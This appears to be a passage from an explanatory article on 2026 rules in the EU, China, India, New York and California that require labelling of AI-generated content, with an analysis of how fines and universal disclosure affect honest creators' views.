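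If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, its maker can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits. The article also requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Uses that the law authorizes for investigating crime are also exempt.

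For small businesses, the maximum EU fine is the lower of the two amounts in the table, so a self-employed creator with a turnover of €50,000 would presumably face at most €1,500. National authorities enforce the rule, and no fine for an unlabelled deepfake seems to have become public.

Article 50 also requires AI providers to mark their output in a machine-readable form. According to Faisal, providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. The marking requirement may matter more to honest creators than the fines, because it could make concealed AI use easier to detect.

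China spreads the duty most widely. AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata, users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must check. Platforms label content as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if they have only found traces of AI. This wording is fairer to people whose work a detector might wrongly flag, but it is unfair to honest users because their declarations earn a less definite label than metadata does.

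China has also reported the most enforcement. In February 2026, its internet regulator said it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. That shows that the authorities penalize creators who don't disclose AI use, but not whether those who do disclose it have done any better as a result.

India requires platforms with at least five million registered users in the country to ask users whether their content is AI-generated, check the answers with technical tools, and label any that is. A platform that knowingly lets violations pass can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules exempt routine, good-faith editing. Platforms may label too much, since they risk more by missing AI content than by mislabelling a photograph.

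New York's law covers advertisements that contain a "synthetic performer", a realistic AI-generated person who isn't a recognizable real one. It applies to anyone who produces or creates such an ad and knows it contains one. That can include a creator who makes a sponsored post, but not a platform that only carries the ad. The law exempts audio ads and, in most cases, ads for films, television programmes and video games that use the performer in the same way as the work itself.

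The fines may be too small to deter a successful advertiser from hiding AI use. In the field test of AI ads, labelling an AI-made ad cut its clicks by as much as 42%. If an ad would bring in $10,000 and income is proportional to clicks, a 42% drop would cost the advertiser $4,200. A first fine of $1,000 wouldn't outweigh that loss even if the advertiser were certain to be caught. A later fine of $5,000 would outweigh it only if the chance of getting caught were above 84%, assuming each ad counts as one violation. Bad publicity might deter a known brand more than either fine.

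California's AI Transparency Act doesn't require creators to disclose AI use. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a visible label, embed a hidden one and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it from files. The 2027 rule targets the gap revealed by the September 2026 test, in which platforms missed many files that still had machine-readable signals.

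### If everyone has to disclose

A universal duty to disclose AI use would give the same label to everyone who complies, so how far it solves the honest creator's problem depends on how many do. The table compares each group with the average AI creator, assuming that the label penalty is 7% and that AI creators compete only with one another for a fixed number of views.

| Share who disclose | Creators who disclose | Creators who conceal and escape |
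|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6.3% | +0.7% |
| 50% | −3.6% | +3.6% |
| 90% | −0.7% | +6.7% |
| 100% | 0% | – |

As compliance rises, honest creators lose less relative to the average, because more of their competitors have the label too. But in every row of the table, creators who conceal AI use still get about 7.5% more views than those who disclose it. Near the bottom, where compliance is highest, almost all of that difference is a gain over the average. A universal duty to disclose therefore still needs enforcement.

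AI creators also compete with people who don't use AI, and a universal duty to declare AI use wouldn't help them there. They would still lose the full 7% against an unlabelled human video. On Snapchat's Spotlight, which doesn't recommend wholly AI-generated videos, the duty could make them lose their reach altogether. Whether that is unfair depends on whether viewers' preference for human work is reasonable.

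Legal duties can also disadvantage the creators whom authorities can find. The EU's rule formally covers creators outside the EU if people inside it see the result, but a regulator can fine a registered business in Madrid much more easily than the anonymous owner of a content farm abroad. The business may therefore comply and lose views to the content farm. Platforms can narrow this gap. Meta, for example, can restrict an account without knowing who owns it or where the owner lives.

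Honest creators are most likely to benefit from rules that make concealed AI use easier to detect and that keep some of the penalty in place after late disclosure. There is no evidence yet on whether any of the 2026 rules has narrowed the difference in views or income between creators who disclose and those who don't. Meta could start to measure this by publishing how many notices it sends, how many creators respond by adding a label, how many appeals succeed, and how many views the affected posts had before and after the notice.
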